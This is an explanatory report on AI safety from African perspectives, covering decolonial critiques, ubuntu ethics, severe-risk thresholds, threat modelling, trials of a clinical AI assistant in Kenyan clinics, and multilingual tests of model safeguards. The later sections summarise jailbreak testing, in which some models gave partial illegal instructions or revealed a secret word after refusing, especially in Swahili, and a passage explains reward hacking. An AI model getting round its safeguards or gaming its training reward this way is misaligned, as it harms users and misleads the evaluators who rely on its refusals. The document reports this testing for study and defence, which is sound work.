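Decolonial critics of AI look for colonial patterns in who builds the technology, who supplies the data and labour, and who benefits. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that Western technology companies repeat such patterns when they bring ready-made "solutions" to the continent, profit from people's data and crowd out local products. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, makes a related argument. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its methods in Kenyan and Nigerian elections. Africans bore the risks of an experiment meant to benefit clients elsewhere. Rachel Adams warns in *The New Empire of AI* (2024) that AI is deepening inequality between rich and poor countries.

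If these critics are right, better testing would leave much of the harm in place. A company could still use a perfectly accurate system to take data from Kenyans and send the profits to California. Safety reviewers would have to begin earlier, by asking who wanted the system, who would own it and whether anyone should build it.

The critique explains a good deal about data labelling but very little about an engineered virus, which would endanger rich and poor countries alike. It can also draw attention away from the role of African governments. Uganda's police used facial recognition technology from Huawei, a foreign company that profited from the sale, but Ugandan officials chose to buy it and decided whom to watch.

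In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a series of essays on AI safety and the "global majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Oceania. Okolo (2025) introduced the series in *A new writing series*, arguing that the dominant discussion of safety is distinctly Western and often favours abstract future scenarios over present harms. Her proposals include testing models on West African school-leaving exams, because existing benchmarks rely heavily on American knowledge.

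The contributors did not agree on a replacement definition. At the series' webinar, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke for Oceania, compared the AI safety movement to a theology and said that safety means controlling present damage, such as the water and energy that data centres consume. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted a broad definition that includes social well-being and fundamental rights. Chege, who represented Africa, defined safety more narrowly as preventing societal harm from frontier AI, though she included current risks that could grow.

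The same people also appear on different sides of the argument. Okolo later co-wrote the paper on severe risk with Ireri and colleagues. Adams and Cecil Abungu, who coordinates ILINA, both signed the white paper by Segun and colleagues.

### What ubuntu would change

Relational ethics starts from the ties between people, whereas much of Western ethics starts from the individual. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) describes African versions in which a person's humanness emerges through relations with others. Several African languages have words, such as ubuntu, botho and obuntu-bulamu, for this interdependence and the conduct it calls for. Associated values include sharing, reciprocity, honesty, harmony, conformity and respect for the dignity of others.

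Suppose a welfare ministry has to choose between two computer programs for deciding pension claims. The first wrongly rejects two eligible people in every hundred, and its decision is final. The second wrongly rejects three, but a local officer has to meet each rejected person before the payments stop. A safety team that compared only error rates would choose the first.

An official who took ubuntu seriously would probably choose the second. She would count the grandchildren who live on a pension among the people affected, and she would want the ministry to face the person it was about to harm. Before the launch, she would ask villages how a wrongful rejection affects a household and its neighbours. If the program used data about an applicant's relatives, she would not consider the applicant's consent enough.

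However, a lawyer who had never heard of ubuntu might also choose the second program, because it gives people a hearing. So might a statistician who counted the errors that remained after the officer's meetings. Ubuntu changes which questions the official asks, but in this case it may not change which program the official chooses.

Ubuntu's values can conflict in harder cases. A police chief could defend surveillance cameras as a way to protect harmony, while an activist could condemn them as a violation of dignity. In *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory and Human Rights in South Africa* (2011), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz responds to complaints that ubuntu is too vague to guide public decisions, neglects individual freedom, and suits small traditional communities better than modern societies. He proposes a more exact principle, roughly that right actions honour relationships in which people share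 a way of life and care about each other's quality of life. This principle would count against secret cameras, since people cannot share in something hidden from them. It is less helpful for judging cameras that most of a town wants but a minority fears.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) finds that existing work on ubuntu and trust in AI tends to be "somewhat superficial" and proposes design principles to make current tools more sensitive to relational trust. Researchers would still need to define ways to measure ubuntu before a tester could use it to pass or fail a system. Fairness was also too general to guide engineers until researchers defined ways to measure it, and they still disagree about which measure to use.

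### Whether to widen the term

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tried to measure what the usual definition of AI safety leaves out. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers in 2025. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

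Silva and Oduro explain this using the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. They conclude that the field calls a harm a catastrophe if it would affect that man and bias if it affects others.

Part of the gap comes from the paper's own classification rules, which placed most research on social bias under ethics. The paper acknowledges this and adds checks that do not depend on the classification. In one check, only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in safety terms. The paper is also about anti-Black racism rather than the position of African countries. Its closest figure for the latter is the number of ethics papers mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives, 42 out of 4,226. Ethics researchers have mostly overlooked these subjects too,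 so moving a harm from one field to the other would not guarantee it more attention.

Only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so the results don't show that research on catastrophe has crowded out other work either. Most of the papers studied how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. The count understates the work on severe risks because it excludes preprints and company reports, where developers publish much of their testing for dangerous capabilities. Even so, ILINA's researchers could use the count almost as easily as their critics could to argue that their own concerns are neglected.

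Supporters of a wider definition can point out that any narrow definition needs a boundary, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp one between catastrophic and other harms. A wider definition could also affect frontier developers' safety policies, which set thresholds at which a company must act, usually for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA's policy covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and the Canadian company Cohere's policy covers harm in ordinary use. Other companies could write similar rules.

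Those who focus on severe risks object mainly that a definition of AI safety covering every harm does not help anyone set priorities. The white paper by Segun and colleagues illustrates the problem. It defines AI safety as a field concerned with frontier models, yet its examples include police cameras, which do not need such models. Its list of risks runs from voice-cloning scams in Ghana to armed groups hijacking military AI, and a ministry with two specialists could not tell from the list which risk to address first. Defenders of the broad definition reply that a narrow list also reflects a choice of priorities, and that the people it leaves out had no part in that choice.

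Some ethicists have the opposite worry, that safety would absorb their subject. After Samuel Segun presented his broad definition at a University of Cape Town webinar, Jantina de Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when it becomes part of safety, according to EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025). People may start to treat political problems as technical ones. A ministry that regarded wrongful pension cuts as a safety defect might repair the software without asking why it was cutting pensions. Silva and Oduro likewise do not want safety researchers to absorb work on race without changing the field's existing terms.

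The label "AI safety" may also be losing some of its value, as the new names of several institutes and of the international network suggest. Campaigners could win the argument over what the term covers just as the institutions with access to the models stop using it. A health ministry that wants a translation tool tested in Hausa can require that in the contract without calling it AI safety.

African governments that have to choose should probably assign most of their domestic staff to deployment harms. They have legal power over the lenders and welfare offices involved, and foreign testers are unlikely to do this work for them. They have less reason to duplicate foreign alignment research. Ireri and colleagues conclude that African conditions are more likely to expose failures common to all countries than to create distinct ones. International talks are a better place to address severe and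 structural risks, since no African government can control them alone. The main exception is a severe risk that depends on local conditions, such as a frontier model's mistakes spreading through hospitals with too few staff and unreliable power.

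## Why a safety test passed elsewhere may fail in an African setting

A safety test provides evidence about a model only under the conditions of the test. An evaluator in London might find that a model gives sound medical advice when it has complete notes, in English, over a fast connection. A nurse in a rural clinic may have none of these, so the result may not hold for her. Ireri and colleagues argue that this portability gap could leave some routes to disaster in Africa untested, and they propose a method for finding those routes. Their paper is conceptual, and they ran no tests. However, researchers have now studied an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics closely enough to check some of the paper's assumptions.

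### Two traps

Ireri and colleagues take two terms from a 2019 paper on fairness in machine learning by Andrew Selbst and four co-authors. Evaluators fall into the framing trap when they test what a model produces but leave out the people, equipment and institutions around it. They fall into the portability trap when they assume a tool that worked in one society will work in another.

Evaluators in any country can fall into the framing trap. In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people who consulted large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) identified a relevant medical condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Neither the usual tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

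*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the portability trap from Nairobi. An AI assistant there flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at the city's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Ireri and colleagues expect such problems to matter more in Africa because of its infrastructure. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers necessary for universal health coverage. Many of these facilities therefore cannot meet the conditions of a test that assumes steady power and a colleague to check the advice. Failures can also spread between services. For example, a power cut can shut down both a clinic's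 vaccine fridge and the phone mast that connects the clinic to the nearest hospital.

These averages show that African working conditions often differ from those in a typical test, but not how often a model gives worse advice as a result. They also hide large differences between a private clinic in Nairobi and a health post in the Sahel. Ireri and colleagues accept that evaluators can never test every combination of language, equipment and user, but want the small share that evaluators do test to include African conditions.

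### How large a harm must be

Ireri and colleagues want evaluators to look first for severe AI risks, which they define as material risks from frontier AI that result in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP. The threshold for deaths is close to the one in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies. American state laws set lower thresholds, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law on frontier AI and 100 in New York's.

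The economic threshold is even less suited to African conditions. Both companies set it at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a loss few African economies could survive.

| Country | GDP | A $200 billion loss as a share of GDP | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | About 6% | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | About 150% | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | More than 24,000% | About $41 million |

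Kenya's $10 billion in foreign reserves would cover a twentieth of a $200 billion loss, while Britain could spend its $175 billion in reserves and borrow the rest. An AI failure that cost Kenya $60 billion, nearly half its annual output, would not count as severe under the companies' thresholds.

Under the 5% rule, the same loss can be severe in one country and not in another. A $50 million loss would be severe in São Tomé and Príncipe, but it would be about 0.04% of Kenya's GDP. Ireri and colleagues intend this because they want to measure how hard it would be for a country to recover. But measuring losses country by country can miss serious harm. If a faulty banking model cost 20 countries 4% of GDP each, the loss would not be severe in any of them. A failure could also ruin one Nigerian state without costing Nigeria 5% of its GDP.

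The threshold for deaths, by contrast, is the same everywhere. Two thousand deaths would be almost 1% of the population of São Tomé and Príncipe, but only about one in 100,000 Nigerians. If a country's ability to recover justifies a relative measure for money, it seems to justify one for deaths too, though few people would say that a death counts for less in a large country.

Ireri and colleagues add a second tier of hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within weeks, after looking at recent conflicts in Africa. Côte d'Ivoire's crisis after the 2010 election, with at least 3,000 deaths in five months, would meet the main threshold. The killing of hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours in Axum, in Ethiopia's Tigray region, would meet the second. Burundi's 2015 political crisis, with an estimated 700 to 1,000 deaths in a year, would meet neither. The final definition they recommend omits the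 second tier, so two teams of evaluators following the same paper could use different thresholds.

### How a danger becomes a disaster

The scheme breaks a risk into three parts. The hazard is the source of danger, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and the exposure is the people and systems within its reach. Because vulnerability and exposure can differ between countries, the same AI model can pose a small risk in one country and a large one in another.

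Ireri and colleagues illustrate this with malaria. In 1955 the WHO began a worldwide campaign to eradicate the disease through sustained spraying but adapted the strategy very little to local conditions. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. Public health systems there were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication, and large areas with malaria had few health services. In 2021 malaria was still the fourth most common cause of death on the continent.

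Ireri and colleagues treat the hazard as the same everywhere, but the mosquitoes that carry malaria in much of tropical Africa spread it unusually well. The campaign's planners also never knew how to deal with tropical Africa, as a history they quote points out, and left out most of the region. The campaign is therefore a better example of planners neglecting a region than of a method that worked elsewhere but failed there.

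A risk has to pass two further tests to count as severe. The first is amplification, meaning the harm would not have crossed the threshold without frontier AI. Courts use a similar test to assign liability. If a militia would have attacked a town anyway, its use of a chatbot to write propaganda does not make the attack a severe AI risk.

The amplification test works badly when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose AI-written rumours and a radio station's broadcasts would each have been enough to start a massacre. Removing only one of them would not have prevented it, so neither counts as amplifying the harm under the test, even though the AI was plainly dangerous.

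The second test, suddenness, excludes slow harms such as loan refusals and lost pensions. The scheme also misses many unprecedented dangers, because the method starts from known disasters and identifies where AI could make them worse. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge this gap and invite others to fill it.

### Working out what to test

Threat modelling means working out how harm could occur, so that evaluators know what to test. Ireri and colleagues describe four established methods and adapt them to African conditions.

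Reference class forecasting is the cheapest method. The forecaster finds similar past events, looks at how they usually turned out, and adjusts for what is new about AI. To judge the danger of AI-written incitement, for instance, she might study episodes in which inflammatory messages spread faster than institutions could respond. Ireri and colleagues recommend the method where money is short because it requires only desk research using public databases. It works poorly where records are scarce, as they often are in places with little money.

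In structured expert elicitation, experts estimate how likely a risk is, and the organiser gives more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. Ireri and colleagues propose dividing the work. AI specialists, who may live abroad, would estimate what future models will be able to do, while African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts would estimate the local effects of those abilities. This suits countries with few AI specialists of their own.

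Scenario planning involves describing several plausible futures and checking whether a policy would work in each. Ireri and colleagues would use it where internet access is poor to trace how AI could harm people indirectly. Villagers who have never used a chatbot can still hear an AI-written rumour on the radio or receive it by text message, and a distant organisation may use AI to make decisions about them without their knowledge. Researchers can hold the planning workshops in person, so participants do not need an internet connection.

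The fourth method, system-theoretic process analysis, treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system, then asks how an instruction could be wrong, late or missing. Ireri and colleagues would add power cuts, slow connections and absent inspectors to the map. They conclude that designers should not rely on a person always being available to step in, and should build systems that fail safely. In countries with weak governments, they would also allow for the chance that officials ignore a warning. However, the method takes a lot of work and detailed knowledge of the system, and weak governments often lack both the staff and the records for it.

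One recommendation for countries at war is to combine several methods and account for group grievances, foreign support for armed groups and public trust in the security forces. Evaluators could then test whether a model will write incitement that exploits local ethnic divisions, or give an armed group information for choosing targets.

Their general advice is to start with quick assessments and examine a risk in more depth only when it looks likely to cross the threshold. They do not apply the whole procedure to any single risk, so it is hard to tell whether two teams using it would reach similar conclusions.

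### Whether AI would misbehave differently in Africa

In all these cases AI makes an existing danger worse. Ireri and colleagues also ask whether Africa could produce its own forms of misalignment, in which the model itself pursues something other than what people intended. They consider three possible sources.

A fault in a model could come from its training process, its architecture or its data. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to score well on some measure, and the model may learn to exploit flaws in that measure, which researchers call reward hacking. The mathematics of training is the same in every country, and African developers use the same architectures as everyone else. African data do differ in language, values and circumstances. Ireri and colleagues argue, however, that all human data come from one broad range of human behaviour. Unfamiliar African data can therefore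 expose a fault that training left in a model, but cannot create a new kind of fault.

They argue this from general principles, without an experiment, but it is plausible. It also gives developers a self-interested reason to pay for African tests, since a fault found in Kigali probably exists elsewhere too. The same fault may still do more damage in Africa. In one of their examples, a model that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests in every language helps someone design a toxic agent in a region where health services are already strained.

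### A clinical assistant, step by step

Ireri and colleagues mention a programme that is a useful test case. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000*, the company and the Gates Foundation are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. The technology news site GeekWire reports that health workers would use the tools for patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and to find medical information in local languages. Ground News' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* reports that the first phase would cover more than 50 Rwandan clinics.

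The programme still seems to be at an early stage. When Bill Gates visited Rwanda in July 2026, allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026) described the programme as a pilot with a goal for 2028, and gave no number of clinics reached. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because in September the Gates Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years on wider access to AI (allAfrica, *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI*, 2026).

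Rwanda's health system is vulnerable partly because it has about one health worker per 1,000 people. The Global Fund, which finances health programmes, reports that before one Rwandan network of health posts introduced a new digital system, problems with electricity, internet or equipment could halt its work for days at a time. About 75% of Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda, and the head of a Rwandan AI company warned in Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026) that tools that do not work in the language would be a serious barrier to care.

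The hazard in the table below is invented. Nobody has reported such a failure in the programme.

| Step | In the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | After an update, the assistant underrates a rare haemorrhagic fever and suggests treating patients for malaria | Illustrative |
| Vulnerability | Few staff can catch the mistake, and a failed connection delays reports to the health ministry | Staff shortage and past breakdowns documented; their effect here illustrative |
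| Exposure | A thousand clinics use the same model and repeat its mistake | Number of clinics planned; a single shared model assumed |
| Critical harm | Infected patients go home, and thousands of people die | Illustrative |
| Amplification | Without the assistant, nurses would have isolated enough patients to contain the outbreak | Illustrative |
| Suddenness | The outbreak overwhelms the health system within weeks | Illustrative |

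Amplification is the weakest row. Early haemorrhagic fever looks much like malaria, so nurses might miss it even without AI. If they would miss it anyway, the outbreak is terrible but not a severe AI risk.

Past outbreaks have had very different outcomes. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, whereas Rwanda contained an outbreak of the related Marburg virus in 2024 after 15 deaths. On that record, a wrong diagnosis alone would probably not cause a catastrophe in Rwanda, because several other safeguards would have to fail as well. A process analysis would look for the ways they could fail, such as when a nurse leaves a patient's sick relative out of her notes, the laboratory is a day's drive away, and district staff mistake the cases for another rise in malaria.

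Evaluators could start by running many written cases through the model with Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. They could then recruit nurses to see simulated patients, give half of them the AI assistant, and cut the connection during some sessions. If the nurses with the assistant isolated fewer infectious patients, the evaluators would have evidence of the danger and of the AI's part in it.

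An error that does not spread from person to person, such as a wrong dose, would have to kill quite often to count as severe. If each of the 1,000 clinics saw 60 patients a day, they would see 5.4 million patients over 90 days, so 2,000 deaths would mean one additional death for every 2,700 patients.

### Evidence from Kenyan clinics

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Since 2024 they have had AI Consult, an assistant inside the electronic medical record that reads and comments on their notes. During the studies it ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

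In the assistant's first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. For Agweyu and colleagues' safety review, a panel of Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The assistant's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, and the physicians found only seven answers poorly adapted to the patient's circumstances or the clinic's resources. This suggests that the model's performance suffers less in a new setting than one might fear, even though nobody had trained it on Kenyan patient data. When the advice was inappropriate, it was often because the assistant suggested tests or drugs the clinics did not have. It also misread local shorthand, once taking "FGC" (fair general condition) to mean female genital circumcision.

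The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, or 7.8%. Clinicians' final notes reflected 67 of these (58%), whereas clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 58% may overstate how often clinicians, who are supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes, adopted them instead. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that in most of them the assistant had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who kept her own plan in such a case was not following the AI. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

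The review also shows why the amplification test needs to compare care with and without AI. The physicians had safety concerns about 37% of the notes that clinicians wrote before consulting the assistant. Counting only the AI's errors would miss the much larger number that clinicians were already making.

Penda rebuilt the assistant in January 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much local work this took. The new version checks every visit automatically and shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice, and a red one that the clinician has to acknowledge. Penda's staff wrote Kenyan guidelines into its instructions. They also ran into two problems that a laboratory test of GPT-4o would not have revealed. At first the assistant commented when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but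 by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. It also raised too many red alerts, so staff had to make it less strict about incomplete medical histories.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the new version of the assistant. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. In that group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several of the paper's co-authors work for OpenAI or Penda, so both companies had an interest in a good result.

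*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, a randomised trial with 9,691 patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant. A treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care or suffered a safety problem. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant. The notes were clearly better with the assistant, and the odds that reviewers found a treatment plan appropriate were about 70% higher.

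An evaluator who read only the notes would have reported a large benefit, which is an example of the framing trap. The assistant may still have helped patients slightly without the benefit showing, because Penda's care was already good and 14 days is a short time. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that one clinician credits the assistant with helping her catch a child's condition, later confirmed by a specialist, that she would otherwise have missed.

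Six patients in the trial died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the assistant. This is reassuring, but the AI group in the main analysis had only 4,693 patients, too few to rule out a dangerous rate of AI-caused deaths. By a standard statistical rule, finding no such deaths among that many patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600. That is higher than the one in 2,700 that would produce 2,000 deaths across 1,000 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

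The trial also left out the conditions in which Ireri and colleagues expect the worst failures. Penda's urban clinics have cloud-based records, regular staff training and fairly good laboratories, and the researchers excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. The results are therefore good evidence about well-run city clinics but much weaker evidence about rural health posts with unreliable power.

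Other researchers are building tests that could fill part of this gap. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau et al., 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 locally written cases. Physicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless et al., 2026) had physicians at two Nigerian clinics examine and treat the same patients as the health workers, and checked common diagnoses with laboratory tests. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash et al., 2025) sets out a plan to record community health workers' consultations in two Rwandan districts and study whether AI could improve the workers' decisions.

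In all such work, it matters what the system is compared against. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the output of an AI-assisted system for monitoring fevers in four districts mostly matched the judgment of village health workers. This is encouraging if the health workers are right, but if they overlook the first cases of an outbreak, a system that agrees with them will too.

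Waiting for perfect evidence can also harm patients. Gates argues in allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) that bringing AI to Africa only after rich countries have benefited would deepen health inequality. According to OpenAI, sub-Saharan Africa is short of about 5.6 million health workers, and without AI many patients would see an overworked clinician or nobody at all. The trial supports careful expansion in clinics like Penda's. In poorer clinics, health ministries could introduce the tools in stages and compare clinics that have them with those still waiting. This would also allow them to study the large number of patients that the trial lacked.

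It is not clear who in Kenya would require that monitoring. The country's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so the trial went ahead with approval from an ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission. Agweyu and colleagues warn in their safety review that developers often update their models, that performance can drift, and that companies have little reason to keep checking unless the law requires it.

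## Testing AI safeguards in African languages

Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add a separate filter to screen users' requests, but they have done most of this work in English. Whether the safeguards also work in Swahili or Hausa is probably the easiest part of the portability gap to measure, because a tester can give a model the same request in several languages and compare the answers. Governments have run such tests through the international network, and in 2026 independent researchers ran larger ones on newer models.

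### Kenya's seat in the international network

Kenya, still the network's only African member, joined at its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States chaired the meeting, and Philip Thigo, the Kenyan government's special envoy for technology, represented Kenya, according to Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The delegates spent two days on AI-generated content, testing general-purpose models and assessing risks from advanced systems. Thigo argued that the network would help countries share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

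Kenya takes part without a full safety institute, since the network also accepts offices that governments assign to the task. One of the network's papers credits a chapter to "Kenya AISI", but Segun and colleagues found no such institute in Africa in 2025, so the label is probably shorthand for a small government team. Australia had not yet set up an institute either when it joined the network's multilingual tests, and it drew on researchers from five outside organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya could similarly borrow staff from its universities.

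When the network changed its name, Britain became its coordinator. Members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists three companion articles by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes. The French article may be the most useful to a small office like Kenya's. It recommends asking which decision a test would inform, starting with light tests, and going deeper only if those reveal something.

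### Who gets to test a model

Anyone can test a released model by paying to use it, or by downloading it if the company has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Testing a model before its release generally requires the company's cooperation. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and its British counterpart has similar voluntary arrangements. The company gives testers access to an early version, sometimes with weaker safeguards, and decides what to fix after they report their findings. The European Commission has more power, because the EU's AI Act lets it demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them.

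Companies make these agreements with individual institutes, so joining the network does not by itself let Kenya examine unreleased models. Members ran the multilingual tests on models that anyone could download.

A country outside the network can still read the guidance and download the multilingual test prompts, which Singapore published with Moonshot, its free testing software. But it misses the experience of running tests alongside established teams and has no say in what they test. The members chose ten languages for the multilingual tests from those in which they had fluent speakers. The ten included Swahili but not Hausa, Amharic or Yoruba.

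Independent researchers have to rely on public access. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in African languages with the help of free credits from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI withdrew two versions of its Grok model before the testing was finished, which left gaps in the results. Free credits are generous, but they mean that a company helps pay for research into its own failures and could stop doing so.

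### The network's multilingual exercise

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the network's multilingual exercise and published a first account of it in February 2025. The full paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026. The exercise's main purpose was to work out how governments could jointly test models in many languages, and the scores were secondary.

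The teams started with 699 English prompts from three public collections. Of these, 251 tested resistance to jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its rules. Another 148 covered privacy, and 100 each covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to check that the models did not refuse everything. The teams combined machine and human translation, had native speakers check the results, and produced more than 6,000 new prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

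Singapore then put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. The team chose this model from a different family because a model may favour answers from related models. Finally, annotators from the participating countries graded the answers in their own languages, and their judgments overrode the third model's where the two disagreed.

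Vij and colleagues call the two models A and B without revealing which is which. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. The result in every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result.

This gap was smaller than earlier warnings about low-resource languages would suggest. The models also did slightly worse in Mandarin and Japanese, which have abundant digital text. English was the weak language on privacy, scoring about 8 points below the best language for Model A and about 14 points below the best for Model B.

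The averages hide a serious weakness in safeguards against jailbreaking, which were the poorest in every language. In Swahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. The two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single harm category in Swahili, so a Swahili speaker's choice of model could matter more than whether they use Swahili or English.

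### What the Kenyan team found

The Kenyan team, apparently four of the paper's 46 contributors, wrote the chapter on Swahili and found that the models often misunderstood prompts. Some answers mixed Swahili with English or were entirely in English. Others repeated the prompt or answered a different question. When the team asked what to do after someone hacks an online tax account, one model explained how to view the account's transactions.

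The models also failed in ways that had less to do with comprehension. When asked for illegal instructions, one model gave some of the steps before stating that the act was illegal. In another answer, a model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. In some cases the same prompt produced a clear refusal in English but partial help in Swahili.

The AI judge also made mistakes. It failed to recognise an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. The judge and the human annotators disagreed on no more than 5% of Swahili answers, compared with 18.9% of Japanese ones, but the low Swahili figure may overstate the judge's accuracy. The Japanese team points out that annotators could see the AI's verdicts while they worked. A tired annotator may pass an answer because the judge has already passed it.

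The Swahili chapter describes these problems but doesn't count them. The Korean team reports 98 prompts on which an attack succeeded only in Korean and 29 on which it succeeded only in English, and the Japanese team tabulated 400 verdicts for each model. Similar counts for Swahili would have let developers see which fault to fix first, and the Kenyan team presumably had most of the data needed to produce them.

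### How far to trust the exercise

The published scores come from one run per language. Singapore had repeated the tests in English, and others had repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. They found the totals stable enough to go ahead. Nobody made the same check for Swahili, in which the models behaved more erratically. Most languages also had only a few annotators. The Korean team found that its four reviewers often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

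Translated prompts also didn't always suit the country where they were used. Some asked about Japanese media figures, who mean little to most Kenyans. Canada's team noticed that one prompt was about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which is legal in Canada because the copyright expired there in 2016. A Kenyan writing prompts from scratch would more likely have asked about mobile money fraud or a local election.

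Both models date from 2024, and Google has since released Gemma 4. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also cautions against using the results to judge whether any model is safe to release.

The network tested hacking ability at the same time. Japan and South Korea supplied translations of those tasks, but nobody supplied a Swahili version. The Swahili results therefore cover only how two old models responded to requests involving crime and private information. They do not show whether a Swahili speaker could get serious help with a cyberattack, which is closer to the severe risks that worry ILINA's researchers.

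South Korea has gone further in its own language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,235 test tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military information, which the country's AI Safety Institute worked on with the American data company Scale AI. The researchers wrote each task in English and Korean. For more than half of the tasks, they also varied whether the people and institutions were American or Korean, to separate the effect of the language from that of the setting. The models they tested generally gave fewer harmful answers to the Korean versions, though the researchers had expected more. The method could work for Swahili and Kenya, but it would require bilingual experts in national security as well as translators.

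### A benchmark written by African testers

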